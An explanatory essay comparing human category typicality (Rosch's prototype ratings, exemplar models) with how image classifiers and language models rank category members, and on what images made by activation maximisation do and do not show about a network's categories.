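# Whether neural network categories resemble human category prototypes, and what the resemblance shows

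## Prototypes, and four things a network's category could mean

A category is a set of things that a person or a machine treats as the same kind, such as dogs, chairs or weapons. People judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. Most English speakers, for instance, find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although they count both as birds. In psychology, a member's typicality is how good an example of the category people judge it to be. Many psychologists explain typicality by a prototype, a summary of the category's typical features that people compare members against.

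Artificial neural networks that sort photographs have categories as well. Each network is a large mathematical function, and engineers use labelled pictures to adjust its numbers until it outputs "dog" for pictures of dogs. Over the past decade or so, researchers have asked whether these categories have the same gradations as human ones, and whether an image made to fit a network's category looks to people like a member of that category. Psychologists care because a network with human-like gradations could serve as a model of human perception. People in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what humans intend, care because they disagree about whether a network that sorts pictures correctly has learned the category people had in mind.

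Both questions are imprecise, because "the network's idea of a dog" could refer to several different things, and the human idea of a dog is also complicated.

### How psychologists measure typicality

The classic laboratory demonstration is Michael Posner and Steven Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). In experiments of this design, the experimenter places nine dots at random on a grid to make a prototype, then shifts the dots to make distortions of it. Participants learn to sort distortions of several prototypes, and see the prototypes only in the test. According to Diamond's *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills*, adults classify the prototypes as reliably as the patterns they trained on, and do worse with new distortions. A natural interpretation is that people average the patterns they see and remember the average.

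Nobody fixes the prototype of a bird in advance, so Eleanor Rosch asked people to judge how well members fit everyday categories. In Rosch (1975), *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, 209 students rated fifty to sixty members of each of ten categories on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one, or not a member at all). She explained in the instructions that some reds are redder than others, and that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy dog" while a Pekinese is less so. She added that these judgements had nothing to do with liking, and that someone might well prefer to own the Pekinese.

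Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with fifty students per category. On a seven-point scale, robins got a mean of 2.16, chickens 4.32 and vultures 4.74. The students' rank order agreed closely with Rosch's for fruit (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order) but less well for birds (0.66). Individual ratings of the chicken had a standard deviation of about two points. A human typicality score is therefore an average over people who partly disagree. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2016), in *Typicality sharpens category representations in object-selective cortex*, used comparisons instead of ratings. They showed people photographs of two kinds of dog at a time, asked which was the more typical dog, and ranked each kind by the share of comparisons it won.

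Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, collected evidence that typicality predicts a great deal about how people use categories. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than the same sentence about a poor example. When asked to list birds, they tend to name typical ones first. Children learn that good examples belong to a category before they learn that poor ones do. Typicality also affects ordinary speech, since one can say that a penguin is *technically* a bird but cannot sensibly say it of a robin.

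Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes a member of a category typical. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories. They weighted each attribute by the number of members in the category that had it, then scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. A high score means that a thing shares many features with the rest of its category. The rank correlation between this score and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Hardly any attribute belonged to all twenty members of a category, but the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Typical members also shared the least with other categories, which matters for networks because a classifier learns by telling categories apart.

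### Averages, memories and ideals

None of this establishes what people store. On the rival exemplar view, people keep no summary at all. They remember individual members and judge a new thing by its total similarity to everything they remember. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, wrote out both views as formulas. In simplified form, if y is the new item, d is the distance between two items, and μ is the average of the category's members, its similarity to the category is

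prototype view: S(y) = exp(−d(y, μ)²)

exemplar view: S(y) = the sum, over all remembered members x, of exp(−β · d(y, x)²)

where β sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The second formula can reproduce the dot-pattern result with no stored average. Put two remembered members at −1 and +1 on a line, so that the average, 0, is something nobody has seen. With β at 0.25 the unseen average gets a total similarity of 1.56 and each remembered member only 1.37. With β at 1 the order flips, 0.74 against 1.02.

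Telling the two views apart therefore takes finer measurements. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* works from the shape of the gradient: comparison with a central prototype makes typicality fall off steeply with distance from the centre, while comparison with the surrounding exemplars leaves it nearly flat. On natural images the contest is close. Battleday and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to some 300,000 human decisions about whether a tiny picture showed a bird or a plane. An exemplar model did best, and several prototype models came out nearly as accurate. Brain scans leave the matter open too. Iordan and colleagues found that typical kinds of dog, car and so on evoked activity closer to the category's average pattern in a region that responds to objects, but the researchers computed that average themselves, and it exists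 whether or not the brain stores anything like it. Rosch would not have been surprised. She complained in 1978 that readers had turned the prototype into a thing in the head, when her ratings described only the structure of people's judgments. (Some philosophers go further and argue that concepts cannot be prototypes at all.)

Lawrence Barsalou added a different complication in 1985. The best example of a category is sometimes an ideal, which may be far from the average. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories even though few or no such foods exist. Later researchers found that ideals affect ordinary categories too, and bananas may be an example. In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) suspected that their raters were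 comparing each photograph with a perfect yellow banana without spots, even though most bananas don't look like that.

### From pixels to class scores, and back

An image classifier starts with a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). OverFeat, one of the networks that Lake and colleagues used, takes a picture of 231 by 231 pixels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Further layers apply filters to those maps, so the features grow more complex with depth, roughly from edges and textures towards parts of objects. By the second-to-last layer, the network has reduced the picture to 4,096 numbers, called its feature values.

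The final step is short enough to write out. Each class j has its own list of weights, one for every feature value x, and the raw class score, or logit, is the weighted sum

yⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ

The network then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to one:

zⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Training adjusts the network's filters and weights to raise the probability of the correct label. OverFeat was trained this way on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. The procedure does not reward the network for giving typical members higher scores, so any tendency to do so is a by-product.

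Logits and probabilities can rank the same pictures differently. Suppose one picture has a dog logit of 8 and a wolf logit of 7, another has 6 and 1, and the other classes are negligible. The first picture has the higher dog logit, but the second has the higher dog probability, 99 per cent against 73, because resemblance to wolves lowers the dog probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, every input gets a top class, even television static, unless the network has a "none of these" option.

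A generator works in the opposite direction, turning random numbers, usually with a label such as "dog", into a picture. It is trained to produce pictures like the real photographs with that label. A classifier estimates how probable the label is given the picture, p(dog | picture), while a generator models how probable the picture is given the label, p(picture | dog). If a picture has features that only dogs have, but in an arrangement that no photograph of a dog would show, the first probability can be near 1 and the second close to 0.

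### Four candidates for "dog"

Suppose a classifier has a single class for dogs, alongside classes for wolves, cats, buses and so on. Its most typical dog, among actual photographs of dogs, could be the one with the highest class score or the one whose feature values lie nearest to the class average. Lake and colleagues computed typicality both ways. The two measures can pick different photographs, because doubling every feature value in a picture doubles its logit, however far that moves the picture from the average. A close-up with very strong fur and muzzle features could have the highest score, while an ordinary dog photographed from a moderate distance is nearest to the average. Another reasonable measure of how central a photograph is would be how densely other photographs in its category cluster around it. Parde and O'Toole (2024), in *Modeling face-Identity "likeness" with a convolutional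 neural network trained for face identification*, asked fifty people how good a likeness each of twenty photographs was of a given person. A face network's features reproduced the pattern of ratings when the researchers measured this density among photographs of that person, but not when they measured distance from the average.

The prototype could also be a constructed image, the one that maximises the dog score. Software begins with random pixels, works out whether making each one slightly brighter or darker would raise the score, changes them all slightly, and repeats. The weighted sum contains no rule that a dog has one head, so if muzzle-like texture raises the score, more of it may raise the score further. The result can be an exaggeration of dog parts or something people cannot recognise. How it looks depends heavily on the image prior, meaning any constraint that keeps the picture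 close to natural images. In human terms, this candidate has more in common with Barsalou's ideals than with an average.

A third candidate is the whole set of inputs that the classifier assigns to "dog". Some researchers call the high-confidence part of this set the perceptual manifold. The set contains the Chihuahua as well as the retriever, but it also contains things that are not dogs. Lake and colleagues note that someone who can look inside a network can alter any image slightly so that the network assigns it to any other category, with as much confidence as they like. The set therefore includes a picture of a bus with the right faint alterations. Lake and colleagues reason that such alterations must be rare in real photographs, since classifiers do well on new pictures, but the altered pictures still belong to the set.

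The last possible meaning is a typical sample from a generator, which is roughly what a person produces when asked to draw a dog. It should look like an ordinary photograph, but it is neither the average picture nor the most probable one. If you draw 10,000 independent numbers from a standard bell curve centred on zero, the most probable list is all zeros, yet almost every list you draw will lie about 100 units away from it. Similarly, the pixel-by-pixel average of many dog photographs is a brownish blur that no good generator would produce.

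An invented example shows how much the candidates can differ. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of dogs, including 400 huskies and 5 pugs. It also has 100 photographs of wolves that the classifier's features cannot separate from the huskies. A classifier that fits this collection well gives a husky a dog probability of 400 in 500, or 80 per cent. It gives a pug nearly 100 per cent, because nothing else in the collection looks like a pug, so a pug is the highest-scoring dog. A generator that fits the same photographs produces eighty huskies for every pug, and a husky is its most common breed. The class average lies somewhere among the breeds, pulled towards the huskies, and perhaps matches no real animal. The score-maximising image would presumably exaggerate whatever separates dogs from wolves, such as flat faces. The accepted set contains the husky, the pug and the doctored bus.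 People who had read Rosch's instructions would probably choose a retriever.

What a claim that networks do or do not share our prototypes means depends on what the researchers compared. Class scores on photographs are little evidence about score-maximising images, and vice versa. It also matters who judged the result. Dozens of people who do not know the intended label provide better evidence than the person who made the image, who knew from the start that it was supposed to be a dog. A second network's judgement is a different kind of evidence again. The hardest question is what else would have produced the same result. If class scores rise and fall with human typicality ratings, a shared prototype would explain the match, but so would a shared set of remembered examples, a training collection full of the breeds people know best, or the fact that a sharp, well-centred photograph of a retriever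 is easy for both people and networks to recognise.

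## Whether networks rank category members as people do

The most direct test is to have people rate how typical each member of a category is, score the same members with a network, and compare the two rankings. Lake and colleagues did this for photographs in 2015, and they had some reason to expect a poor match. A classifier learns from labels alone, and in laboratory studies, people who learn two categories by label tend to pick up whatever separates the two and often miss the prototype of either. But with a thousand classes, a thousand prototypes might be easier to learn than a separate rule for each of the 499,500 pairs.

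### Bananas, bathtubs and teapots

The researchers picked eight everyday classes from ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which the networks had trained: banana, bathtub, coffee mug, envelope, pillow, soap dispenser, table lamp and teapot. For each class they found sixteen new photographs through Google, since a network might score a photograph highly merely because it had trained on it. Every photograph showed one large object from a standard view. Thirty Americans, recruited online, saw all sixteen photographs of a class together, then rated each from 1 to 7 for how well it fitted their idea of the category.

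Lake and colleagues tested three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They measured typicality from the output of the last layer, using the logit in one analysis and the probability in another. As a baseline, they trained a simpler classifier on ImageNet photographs using SIFT, a hand-designed method that describes a picture by counting small local patterns.

With probabilities, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet, 0.63 for GoogLeNet and 0.28 for the baseline. Logits gave similar results (0.65 to 0.69). The correlations varied widely by category, however. The three networks scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for bananas, but between 0.07 and 0.38 for teapots. With only sixteen photographs, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the teapot results are compatible with no relation.

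The researchers also scored new pictures at each layer of OverFeat and AlexNet by how close they were to the average of 1,300 training photographs of the class. The match with people's typicality judgments improved steadily with depth and reached the same 0.67 at the last layer. Averaging simple picture features, even over many examples, therefore does not reproduce human typicality.

Networks that recognised images more accurately did not match human ratings more closely. In the annual ImageNet contests, a group of GoogLeNets had an error rate of 6.7 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for a group of OverFeats, yet GoogLeNet was no closer to the human ratings. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) came to a similar conclusion about later vision models and judgments of visual similarity.

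Some of the mismatches have fairly mundane explanations. People thought rectangular bed pillows were more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat scored the couch pillows higher. ImageNet contains few bed pillows. A red bathtub got a low score because the network's top answer for it was "dining table". But OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as the perfect yellow bananas that people favoured, and more photographs of real bananas would probably not fix that.

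### How high a correlation could go

The raters disagree among themselves, so no network should be expected to score a perfect 1. Lake and colleagues estimated the best possible score in the usual way, by splitting the raters into two random halves, averaging each half's ratings, and correlating the averages. Over 25 splits, the correlation averaged 0.92, from 0.85 for soap dispensers to 0.97 for table lamps. This is a slight underestimate, because each half has only fifteen raters and so a noisier average than all thirty. The standard correction puts the best possible score at around 0.98. Disagreement among the raters therefore does not explain why the networks scored only 0.67.

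In other experiments, networks explain much more of people's typicality judgments. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, reanalysed an experiment in which people saw five photographs from a category and picked the most and the least typical. The analysis covers 785 categories, with about thirty people answering for each. With twenty possible answers, guessing is right 5 per cent of the time. The best model was right 15.3 per cent of the time. Predicting one person's answer from everyone else's is right only 32.75 per cent of the time, so the model covered a bit more than a third of the distance from guessing to that ceiling.

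That best model measured distance from a category average, in the features of an ImageNet classifier. Inbar and Golan compared it with fourteen other models. Some used features from differently trained networks, and some replaced the average with remembered examples or with a linear boundary of the kind classifiers use. The linear boundary gave the most accurate classification, but not the closest match to people. None of the fifteen models reliably matched people better than all the others did. In simulations where one model supplied the "human" answers, that model was easily the best match, so the fifteen do make different predictions. One set of five photographs per category may be too little data to choose between them.

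Sparse data can hide agreement in other tests too. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) found that the models correlated strongly with human similarity judgments averaged over whole categories, but only modestly with judgments of individual pairs of pictures. Most of those pairs had only one or two human ratings.

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes each of 1,854 objects by a list of numbers computed from people's judgments. Across nine categories, an object's closeness to its category average in these numbers had a median correlation of 0.55 with published typicality norms. A network's correlation of 0.4 with similar norms is therefore better than it sounds, since even a description built from human behaviour reaches only 0.55.

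### Five birds and a second explanation

A high correlation poses a problem of its own, as an invented example can show. Suppose people rank photographs of five birds from most to least typical, and a network's dog-or-bird classifier gives each one a bird score. The last column ranks the photographs by how much of the frame the bird fills.

| Bird | People | Network | Share of frame |
|---|---|---|---|
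| Robin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Eagle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Penguin | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between the two ranks of each bird. For n birds,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Between people and the network, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (A random shuffle of five birds does at least this well about one time in fifteen.)

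The share of the frame has a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking, which is higher than the network's, although it measures nothing about birds. It also has a correlation of 0.9 with the network. One can calculate how much agreement between people and the network remains once the share of the frame is accounted for:

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ −0.05

The correlation of 0.8 could arise either because the network has a bird prototype like ours or because it gives high scores to large, clear birds, which happen to be the typical ones in this collection.

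The 2015 experiment partly guards against this problem. All its photographs showed one large, unobstructed object, and a crude rule based on size or sharpness should also have helped the SIFT baseline, which did poorly. The experiment does not guard against subtler versions, such as a training collection in which the typical kinds of mug are also the most numerous.

Word frequency is the obvious confound in comparisons that use words. Some birds are mentioned more often than others, both in what people read and hear and in the text that language models learn from. People and models may both rank a familiar bird as typical because its name appears so often.

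One way to avoid these problems is to use categories that have no names or photographs. Maldegem (2025) trained three image networks on dot patterns, following one of Posner and Keele's experiments. None of the three reproduced the human results. However, AlexNet and a later network, DenseNet-121, classified the unseen prototypes more accurately than new distortions, which Maldegem interprets as a weak bias towards the prototype. So some of the effect remains without the influence of familiarity and photography, but it is much weaker than one would expect from the figure of 0.67.

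### How good a bird is a penguin?

Networks do much worse at matching people's judgments of whether a penguin is a good example of a bird than of whether a photograph shows a good example of a banana. The bird question is closer to what Rosch asked. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) tested language and vision models on 27 categories. The human data came from 250 people who had thirty seconds per category to write down as many members as they could. An item's typicality was the share of people who wrote it down. This is a common measure, but it probably mixes typicality with familiarity even more than ratings do.

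For the vision models, the researchers collected several photographs of each item, put most of them on a white background, and averaged the network's features for each item. The average over all the items served as the category's prototype. The best vision model had a mean rank correlation of 0.146 with people's rankings. AlexNet had 0.140, and most of the others were below 0.1.

AlexNet scored 0.67 in the 2015 experiment, and several changes since then may explain the difference. ImageNet labels robins and king penguins separately, so a network can be trained on it without learning a category for birds in general. Vemuri and colleagues acknowledge that the white backgrounds look unlike the training photographs. People also rated the word "robin" rather than the pictures, while the network processed pictures of particular robins, and the choice of picture matters a great deal. In a pilot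 with birds and a network called VGG-19, the researchers drew one photograph per species at random, a hundred times, and the correlation with people's ratings ranged from −0.25 to 0.47. Averaging several photographs per species gave a correlation of 0.24.

Models trained on text did better. The best, MiniLM, reached 0.429. GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors (lists of numbers computed from which words occur near each other), reached 0.421. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.412 on the names of the items and 0.265 on photographs of them, so learning from captions may have brought its image features closer to human categories. Combining MiniLM and AlexNet gave 0.50, but the researchers fitted the combination to the human data, which guarantees some improvement.

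Filus and Domańska (2025), in *What is the doggest dog?*, are more optimistic. They report that 42 networks trained on ImageNet largely agree with one another about the prototypes of everyday categories such as bird and fish, and that these prototypes largely fit human typicality. They used three methods to extract each category's best example and its worst, which they call the anti-prototype. One method depends on a random starting point, so they ran it 500 times for each network and category. The notes to the code, which iitis (2024) released under the same title, describe the results for each network in detail but mention no human raters. Without ratings, the claim of a human match is weaker evidence than a correlation like the one from 2015. The agreement among networks is also less surprising because all 42 learned from the same collection, so any gap in it, such as a shortage of bed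 pillows, would affect them all.

A typicality gradient is easy to find in a network if it doesn't have to match human judgments. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, define an image's typicality by its weighted distance from the average features of its category's typical members. They evaluate the measure largely on practical tasks such as classification and image description, where it may well be useful. But some members of any category will always lie closer to the average than others, so every network has a gradient of this sort, even one that ranks penguins as the most typical birds.

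### Boundaries and gradations in language models

Language models can be tested on far more items. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the ratings from three 1970s studies, two of them by Rosch, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then examined the word vectors inside more than forty models to answer two questions.

The first was whether the models group items into the same categories as people. An algorithm sorted the vectors into clusters, and the researchers compared the clusters with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. They report an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a model and about 0.55 for the best layer inside it. (Their own detailed table gives most models far lower figures for the entering vectors, often under 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the average in the text.)

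The second question was whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, in line with the human ratings. The correlations with those ratings were weak. On Rosch's 1975 ratings, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, reached 0.16. BERT-large, a model about two hundred times smaller, reached 0.28, and the older Word2Vec vectors reached 0.35. CLIP's text component reached 0.53 on a small set of 48 items but only about 0.3 on the larger sets. The layers that separated categories best often matched the typicality ratings less well. For BERT-large, using the layer that best separated categories lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.15.

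Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but lose the gradations within them, because training pushes the models to compress information more tightly than people do. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they could also mean that the distance between two word vectors is a poor measure of what a model has learned about a category such as birds. Vemuri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, which used a different test and found that large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 reached correlations of about 0.40 with human ratings in ten categories. In the vectors that Shani and colleagues measured, RoBERTa-large scored 0.04 on Rosch's ten categories and GPT-2 Medium scored 0.06. The size of this gap suggests that the choice of test affects the result at least as much as the choice of model.

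The ceiling on how closely a network's ranking could match people's is also uncertain. Shani and colleagues do not report one, and when Uyeda and Mandler repeated Rosch's ratings, their order for birds matched hers only loosely.

Researchers could avoid using vectors by asking a model to rate from 1 to 7 how typical a penguin is as a bird. This would also work for closed commercial models, whose vectors researchers cannot inspect. However, the answers might simply repeat the psychology literature, where robins and penguins are stock examples. They may also be sensitive to irrelevant details. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had vision-language models, which take both text and pictures, rate how concrete words are and how easily they call up a mental image. When an unrelated photograph accompanied the word, human ratings rose by a negligible 0.05, while the models' ratings generally rose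 by more. The study did not test typicality ratings, but there is no obvious reason why they would be unaffected.

### Unusual members

Even a strong, well-controlled correlation mostly reflects how a network ranks ordinary members, because most members are ordinary. Imagine 100 birds that people have ranked from most to least typical. A network keeps the first 95 in the same order but moves the five least typical to the top. Each of the 95 ordinary birds drops five places and each of the other five rises 95, but the rank correlation is still 0.71. This matches the best average correlation in the 2015 experiment, which Lake and colleagues got by combining their three networks.

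The sample may not include unusual members. The 2015 photographs showed a wide range of mugs and lamps, but always unobstructed and from a standard view. Performance on good examples also doesn't reliably predict performance on bad ones. In *Category systems for real-world scenes*, classifiers were consistently more accurate on scenes whose category people agreed about than on scenes whose category they disagreed about.

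In a starker case, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on twenty photographs of glass figurines, half of them animals and half man-made objects. A pilot had confirmed that people could name the figurines, but neither network's top answer was correct for any of them. These errors may be excusable, since a glass schooner is not a real schooner. But AlexNet is the same design that matched people's ratings of bananas at 0.80, and no one could have predicted its failure on the figurines from that score.

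## Images made to maximise a class score

Ranking photographs can only show how a network treats the photographs in a collection. Activation maximisation instead constructs a new image, searching for the one with the highest score for a chosen class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were among the first to do this with a classifier trained on ImageNet. They described the result as representative of the class, as far as the network's scoring is concerned. An image with the highest possible score need not be a typical member of any class.

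### How the search works

The network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed while the image changes. The network receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, and the search adjusts all of them at once.

1. Choose a start image. Most researchers use random noise, though Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the class score. This is a list with one entry for each number in the image, giving how fast the score would rise if that number increased slightly. The calculation, called backpropagation, is the same one that engineers use to train networks.
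3. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score reaches a chosen threshold, or until a fixed number of steps have passed.

If x is the image, a(x) its class score and ε the step size, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

With a step size ε of 0.1, a red value of 0.50 rises to 0.70 if its gradient entry is 2 and falls to 0.40 if the entry is −1. The program recomputes the gradient at every step because each pixel's effect on the class score depends on the other pixels.

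The class score can be the logit or the probability. Simonyan's group used the logit, because a search can raise the probability of "dog" just by removing whatever looks like a wolf. They also tried the probability and got less distinct pictures. In a survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) suggest another reason the pictures were less distinct. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, so if "dog" starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the first steps of the search are tiny. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this factor. A drawback of the logit is that raising it for one antelope, the hartebeest, can raise the logit for another, the impala, even more.

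### From static to recognisable pictures

In earlier work, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for high-scoring images with almost no constraints. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet gave the chosen class a probability of 99.99 per cent, which produced mostly unrecognisable images. They also used evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images at random and keep the ones that score higher. When they mutated every pixel separately, the images looked like television static, and for 45 of the thousand classes AlexNet gave the class a probability of at least 99 per cent. When they instead mutated formulas that draw regular patterns, the median probability across all classes was 88 per cent.

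Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images. Some of the patterned images contained features of the target class, such as the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, or red stitching on white for a baseball. Many repeated these features, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the score a little. The researchers concluded that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, which may be a small part of what its members typically look like.

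Researchers responded by adding an image prior, often a penalty that the search subtracts from the class score. Some penalised extreme pixel values, others differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blurred the image slightly at every step. Another trick is jitter, which shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each update. A speckle that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters then gains little, because it will be somewhere else at the next step. (One can also leave the search alone and change the network, by training it to resist small alterations to an image.)

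*Inceptionism*, a post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) on Google's research blog, described turning noise into pictures of bananas by maximising a network's score for that class. They wrote that the search did not work very well on its own, but did once they required the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated. Such constraints improve texture more than layout. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues collected for their survey, a search for "bell pepper" tends to produce several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture.

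Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, got much more realistic results by searching over the inputs to an image generator instead of over pixels. The generator turns 4,096 numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. To find the numbers whose picture had the highest class score, they followed the gradient back through the classifier to the picture, and then through the generator to its inputs. Many of the results look almost like photographs, such as a single table lamp, with shade and base, in the middle of the frame.

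### Why the maximum is not the average member

One might blame the strange images on badly trained networks. But even a perfect classifier would have the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose an input is a point in the plane, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ that each lie between −4 and 4. There are two equally common classes. Members of class A scatter around the point (1, 0) and members of class B around (−1, 0), in both cases following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Up to a shared constant, the density of each class is

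A: exp(−((x₁ − 1)² + x₂²)/2)

B: exp(−((x₁ + 1)² + x₂²)/2)

The best possible classifier scores a point by the logarithm of the ratio between the two, called the log-odds. The x₂ terms cancel, which leaves

log-odds = ((x₁ + 1)² − (x₁ − 1)²)/2 = 2x₁

This score keeps rising as x₁ increases, so the highest-scoring input lies at the edge, where x₁ = 4. That is three standard deviations from the mean of class A, and only about one member in 740 would lie that far out in that direction. The classifier gives the class mean an 88 per cent probability of belonging to class A, and the input at the edge 99.97 per cent.

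The other coordinate, x₂, does not affect the score. The points (4, 0) and (4, 4) get the same score, although inputs near the second are about 3,000 times rarer in class A. Since the gradient in the x₂ direction is zero everywhere, a search leaves x₂ at its starting value. An image may have many thousands of directions that affect the score as little as x₂ does. If the search starts from noise, the noise in those directions remains, which is probably part of why unconstrained searches produce static.

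Now add a prior that penalises distance from the origin, with a strength k that the experimenter chooses. The search maximises

2x₁ − (k/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2 − kx₁ = 0 and −kx₂ = 0, so the best input is (2/k, 0) if k is at least 0.5. Its x₁ value is 2 when k = 1, 1 when k = 2, and 0.5 when k = 4. The optimum matches the class mean only when k = 2, and nothing in the classifier determines that value. An experimenter who tried several penalty strengths and kept the most typical-looking result would find the mean, but only by already knowing what a typical member looks like. Simonyan and colleagues used the same penalty, with a constant λ in place of k/2.

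The value x₂ = 0 comes entirely from the prior. If both classes move up, so that their means are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), the log-odds are still 2x₁ and the search still ends at (2/k, 0). With k = 2, the search originally ended exactly at the class mean, but now it ends three standard deviations away.

A better prior would fix this. If the experimenter knew how common every possible input is, p(x), they could add log p(x) to the classifier's log p(A | x). By Bayes' rule, the sum equals log p(x | A) plus a constant, so it is highest at the mean of class A wherever the classes lie. But much of the result would then come from p(x), which the classifier never had to learn. An image generator is a rough substitute for p(x), so much of the lifelike table lamp may likewise come from the generator rather than the classifier.

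Unlike this example, real networks are nonlinear, and they have many more classes. A feature that dogs share with wolves doesn't help distinguish the two, but it still separates dogs from buses. With a thousand classes, fewer features should be irrelevant, so the highest-scoring image may look more like an ordinary member of its class. The example proves that the highest-scoring image need not be close to the average, but it doesn't show how far apart they are in AlexNet.

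### What comes from the prior and what from the network

Experimenters choose their priors by looking at the pictures. In the generator study, Nguyen and colleagues tried settings at random and kept the ones that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable it was.

Explainable Intelligent Systems argues in an essay that an intelligible image made this way is poor evidence that the network itself is intelligible, because researchers keep the changes to their procedure that make the images more intelligible. The group compares this practice to trying statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. This is a good reason to distrust a single impressive image, but a lot in the image may still come from the network.

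The generator study tested this. The researchers trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half made up of ordinary ImageNet photographs and half of altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third. Then they ran the search on all three networks with the same generator. The images for the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurry, while those for the ordinary classes were often coherent. Since the generator was the same throughout, the difference must come from the networks. But the test can't measure how much the generator adds to the coherence of an ordinary lamp, because every image was made with the generator.

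A second experiment bears more directly on typicality. Many of the optimised dogs were blobs of fur rather than animals with four legs. The researchers looked at the training photographs and found that few of them showed the whole object in a standard view: 4 per cent for the Irish terrier and 2 per cent for the school bus, against 31 per cent for the table lamp and 49 per cent for the brambling, a kind of finch. They then moved the standard views of five such classes into classes of their own and trained a new network. For the new classes, the search produced standing terriers and entire buses. The optimised image therefore depends on how photographers happened to frame the object, which is a different matter from how good an example people think it is. (The dividing line isn't sharp, since cups had 18 per cent standard views and came out badly, while joysticks had 19 per cent and came out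 well.)

The generator also produced better-looking images for CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, than for GoogLeNet or a 50-layer ResNet, which are more accurate classifiers. It had been trained to reconstruct pictures from CaffeNet's features, so a worse-looking image is weak evidence that a network's categories are less like ours.

### The dumbbells with arms

When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images to maximise a network's score for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

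The arms in the dumbbell images are good evidence about the network because they can't have come from the prior. A rule that neighbouring pixels should be correlated contains no information about arms. Arm-like features must therefore have raised the dumbbell score, and the network can only have learned that connection from its training photographs. Arms would be harder to interpret in images made with a generator trained on photographs, because the generator might have supplied them.

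An image made to maximise the "dumbbell" score can include an arm even if most of the dumbbell photographs in the training set had none. Suppose that arms appear in 30 per cent of dumbbell photographs and in 1 per cent of all others, and that a classifier adds up the evidence from separate features. An arm then adds ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4, to the log-odds of "dumbbell", while the absence of an arm subtracts only about 0.35. The highest-scoring image will therefore include an arm, even though 70 per cent of the dumbbell photographs don't, and the classifier will have little trouble recognising those. The training set may have had no dumbbells without arms, but a much weaker association would produce the same image.

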